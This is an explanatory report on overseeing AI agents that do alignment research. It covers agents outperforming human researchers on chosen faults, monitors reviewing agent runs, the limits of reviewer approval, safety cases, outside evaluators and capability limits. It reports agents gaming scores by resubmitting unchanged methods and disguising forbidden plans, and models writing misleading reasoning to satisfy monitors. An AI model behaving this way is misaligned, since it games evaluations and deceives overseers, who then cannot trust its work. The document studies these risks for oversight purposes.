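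For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, and the agents took about six hours on average to overtake it. But the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes a lucky high score more likely. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. The company says the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal.

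The agents also did no better in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea than in 30 that did not. Li and colleagues' agent, by contrast, built harder benchmarks when people gave it detailed direction. The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues had already steered the work. They chose the ten faults, the models and the benchmarks, and validated each benchmark before using it. They also banned methods that copied a stronger model or used benchmark data, and rejected any that clearly lowered scores in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

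Models did much of the checking during the work. Opus 4.8 had to approve the agents' code before each training run, although the agents were also built on Opus 4.8. After the runs, a monitor searched the records of 1,601 attempts for cheating, and Opus 4.8 confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight they had tried to disguise a forbidden plan. The true rate could be higher, because a reviewer built on the same model as the agents may share their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

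A weaker model also repaired a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full training. People would need a similar arrangement if a model they trusted had to correct its successor. But the scores cover only the ten chosen faults, and Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise its score on the same kind of test.

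### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

Chen and colleagues picked faults that benchmarks could measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research can't be checked that way. Somebody has to judge whether good behaviour in a test means that a more capable model will behave well in use, and nobody can safely find out by putting the model into use. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible ether, and experiments eventually corrected them. Researchers might discover a similar mistake about a powerful AI system only after the system had done serious damage.

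Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect AI-written research to contain mistakes that reviewers are especially bad at catching, because training on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes they notice. Suppose 100 reports contain ten obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and ten subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They catch ten errors and miss ten. Training then reduces the obvious errors to one but the subtle ones only to nine. Reviewers now catch 1.8 errors on average, 82% fewer than before, but miss 8.2, only 18% fewer.

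Several pieces of evidence can also share one mistake. If a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing any one test, its chance of passing ten independent tests is about six in a million. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption, which would let the model pass them all, its chance of passing all ten is at least 10%. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues think that existing methods such as debate do not solve this problem well.

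Their argument is strongest as a warning against trusting a large body of AI-written evidence just because it all agrees. They accept that human research also contains errors, and don't measure how much harder AI errors are to find.

### When approval becomes a formality

After finding 500 recommendations sound, a reviewer may see little reason to read the next one closely. If they start approving everything, they still have the final say, but their review delays the results without changing them.

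In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a company's ability to oversee research and the oversight it actually carries out. Automation could improve both, because agents leave detailed records and a company can watch them continuously, which human staff would not accept. But people who no longer do the research may lose the close knowledge they need to spot errors, or may give agents instructions without following the work. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI.

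A high approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers are catching errors, because the rate will be high if the work is good and also if nobody is checking it. A company could test this by planting errors in the work. If reviewers catch 18 of 20, their approval is some evidence that the work is sound. If they catch three, their approval is close to a formality, and the company needs to give them more time or less to review.

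Reviewers also rely on models' written reasoning, known as chain of thought. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some advanced internal models had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or writing misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. This secondhand, anonymous account is weak evidence of how common the behavior is.

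Developers can make the problem worse by accident. If they penalise a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought, it may learn to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI's training guidelines therefore include preventing training on chain of thought, as Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

### Safety cases before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it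 will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

卜 describes the process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines. The document has to cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company contains the model and how it monitors the run. Another team member looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the people doing the training have to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

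The dissenting report is a sensible defence against nominal approval, because it makes disagreement part of somebody's job. The automatic pause is useful too, but it might not have helped on September 20, when the delay came after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. Mowshowitz would give vetoes to the board and to technical staff as well, so that no single level of management holds them all. He calls the guidelines a good list but doubts they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

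Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to relying on safety cases at all. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of being dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make judgements without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to let work continue, and companies could continue dangerous work with the auditors' approval. He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. He would rather have limits now, such as barring companies from using models made in the past six months for AI research. Westover is mainly discussing safety cases for deploying a model. OpenAI's version would apply earlier, which partly answers his objection about timing, but it doesn't show how to make a convincing case.

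A weak safety argument can still be useful if outsiders can read it, because it gives them something specific to challenge. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research, but it concluded that the company's evidence did not establish this and relied partly on its own tests instead. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a no.

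### Outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outsiders examine their work from the inside. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can ask them to remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data and details of how a model is built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need permission to publish.

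An evaluator with this kind of access could see how staff respond to alerts and whether their reviews ever change a decision, which no test of a finished model can show.

The evaluators' independence varies. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

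All of this is voluntary, and the companies have considerable control over what outsiders see. Because METR has the right to publish, ignoring a problem can embarrass Anthropic, but Anthropic still decides whether to stop a training run.

### Waiting until people can monitor a system

If oversight can't keep up with more capable systems, developers could limit capability until oversight catches up. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The limits could rise as safeguards improve.

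OpenAI would set these limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on the logarithm of this measure, where lower is better. A model at about 0.76 began solving open maths problems, and OpenAI expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on levels they won't pass until they reach a milestone, such as finding a successor to monitoring models' written reasoning. Neither his post nor the press report mentions another developer agreeing to this.

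Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason longer makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A model could therefore become harder to oversee while staying within the limit. Developers would also need a reliable test of whether they can monitor a model. A model that had learned to write reasoning to satisfy its monitors might easily pass a poor test.
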